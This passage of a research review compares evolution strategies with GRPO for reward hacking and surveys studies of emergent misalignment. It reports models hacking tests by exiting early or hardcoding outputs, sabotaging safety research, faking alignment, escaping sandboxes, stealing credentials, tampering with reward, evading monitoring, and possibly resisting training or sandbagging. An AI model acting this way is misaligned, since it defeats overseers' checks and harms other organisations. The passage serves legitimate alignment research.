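Ackermann and colleagues provide indirect evidence that some hacks are narrow. In a summarisation experiment, they measured how much the reward fell when they made small random changes to the weights. Within each stage of training, the reward model became more accurate on the model's responses as this fall got smaller. Their gradient penalty, which favours weights where small changes affect the reward less, also reduced hacking. But their proof assumes that actions vary continuously and that the true reward changes smoothly, and neither assumption strictly holds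 for text. They also warn that their method could favour a broad region of weights where the reward is wrong, and ES carries the same risk.

Commenters on the forum post doubt that hacks are generally more fragile than honest solutions. Many exploits are simple habits, such as padding an answer or ending a program before its tests run. A model that has firmly learned such a habit would probably keep it after a small random change to its weights. One commenter suggests testing this by adding noise to the weights of a model that has learned a hack and recording how quickly its reward falls. The test takes little compute because it requires no further training.

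Averaging also does not exclude a narrow exploit if its reward is large enough. If one of 30 copies finds a loophole worth thousands of points while the others all score about the same, its standardised score is 5.4. With Qiu and colleagues' Countdown settings, a single update would then move the weights about 9 per cent of the way towards that copy.

Qiu and colleagues also blame GRPO's sampling, which gives the model a chance to produce a hack at every token. In the conciseness experiment, each GRPO run generated 60,000 training responses. A nonsense answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about six times, and GRPO could then reinforce it. ES used greedy decoding, so a copy of the model would write that answer only if the noise made its tokens the most probable ones. This could explain why ES found no hack, but not why ES would avoid a hack after a copy had produced one. If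 greedy decoding is the main reason ES found no hack, ES would lose much of its advantage when its copies sample their responses.

Reward hacking can also occur without gradients. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used a program called GEPA to search for instructions that raised a model's reward without changing its weights. In environments with exploitable rewards, GEPA found hacks and added them to the instructions in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and preserved its legitimate gains. Hacks learned through ES are harder to read and delete because they are stored in the weights.

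### ES with learned reward models

Very few experiments have tested ES with a reward model trained on preferences, where over-optimisation is most likely. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is one exception. After a short supervised stage, it used evolutionary search to adjust only a few thousand numbers in a low-rank adapter, and compared this with using GRPO to train a whole adapter of the same type.

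Korotyshova and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with ESSA and with GRPO on a dataset about helpfulness and safety. ESSA scored higher than GRPO on the reward model used in training. But when GPT-4o judged the two models' responses to new prompts, each method won 12 per cent of the comparisons and the other 76 per cent were ties. ESSA's higher reward therefore brought no visible gain in quality, which is consistent with mild over-optimisation. With so many ties, though, the comparison may have missed small improvements.

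In a second experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B and a different reward model, both methods made responses longer, by 19 per cent with ESSA and 15 per cent with GRPO. The adapter moved less with ESSA, and the randomness of its choices stayed closer to that of the starting model:

| Measure | Before | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Entropy of the model's choices | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
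| Relative change in the adapter | 0 | 2.403 | 4.233 |

These results do not show that ES is generally safer with learned rewards. They are also weak evidence about the version that Qiu and colleagues used, which changes every weight and so has many more ways to exploit a reward. There appears to be no published experiment that trains a model with ES in coding environments with known exploits and then tests its behaviour elsewhere.

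### Faults in supervised and preference data

A model trained to imitate reference text also learns the errors in it. Preference data has a similar weakness, because annotators may favour long or confident answers over correct ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models trained directly on preferences relied more on simple features such as length. Developers can at least inspect stored data before training, whereas an exploit may first appear partway through a reinforcement learning run.

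Harm is harder to catch by inspection when it spreads beyond the subject of the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code written in response to ordinary requests. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes.

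*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early could prevent the misalignment while preserving the narrow skill.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

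Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without any harmful examples to imitate. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in exploitable coding environments that the company had used in production. Synthetic documents or hints in the prompt helped the models find the exploits. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

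The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The models still hacked, but the misbehaviour did not spread to other behaviour. Supervised training on insecure code gave a similar result when the code was requested for teaching. In both cases, a harmless explanation for the behaviour prevented the model from generalising it more broadly.

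Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B and GRPO. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly, and the prompt hinted at both exploits. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. With inoculation prompting, misalignment stayed close to the level in those runs.

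They also tried to prevent the effect by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, but after learning to hack, it became more misaligned than hacking models that had not read the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The model's stated opinions were therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from later rewards.

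Other attempts had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open replication at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit for the models they tested. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned.

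Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a much stronger model, the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus, in 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

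However, the model appeared aligned when there was no grader to satisfy and no reward for misbehaving. It showed no tendency to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misbehaviour was therefore narrower than in the 2025 study, but harder to detect, since ordinary alignment tests often lack an obvious grader.

Few studies directly compare supervised training with reinforcement learning, and the studies above differ in their models, data and tests. The closest to a direct comparison is EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack from one problem to another. In supervised experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised the tendency to hack much more readily than Qwen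 3 did. This suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but it does not establish which training method is riskier. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same hacked responses, once as reference text and once as rewarded samples.

### Models that influence their own training

A model that trains on its own samples can influence what it learns, because its choices determine which behaviour receives a reward. If it can detect that it is in training, it could in principle act to protect its current goals from change. Jose and Stastny note that increasingly capable models may resist training in this way or by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below their ability. Qi and colleagues looked for a related behaviour, pursuing reward beyond the current task, and did not find it in their model. ES also scores text that copies of the model write, so resistance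 to training remains possible.

### What would settle whether ES is safer

A convincing experiment would train the same model with ES and GRPO in an environment with known exploits, such as Jose and Stastny's coding problems. One set of tests would supply the exploitable reward, and a second, correct set would measure whether the programs worked. Researchers would compare the methods at the same level of exploitable reward, since a method that has optimised less will usually have hacked less. They would also include every hacked run in the results. With ten runs per method, five hacked GRPO runs and no hacked ES runs would be convincing, because a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time if the methods were equally prone to hacking.

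Running ES with both greedy decoding and sampling would show how much of any advantage comes from decoding. Varying the size of the noise would test the argument about narrow exploits. If that argument is right, more noise should reduce hacking, as long as the copies still work.

Another useful experiment would start ES from a model that had already learned to hack through GRPO. If ES moved away from the exploit while it still earned a higher reward than a legitimate solution, averaging over nearby weights would be protecting against hacking. If the model kept hacking, ES would at best be less likely to discover exploits, and a hint in the prompt or a single copy of the model that found the exploit might remove that advantage.
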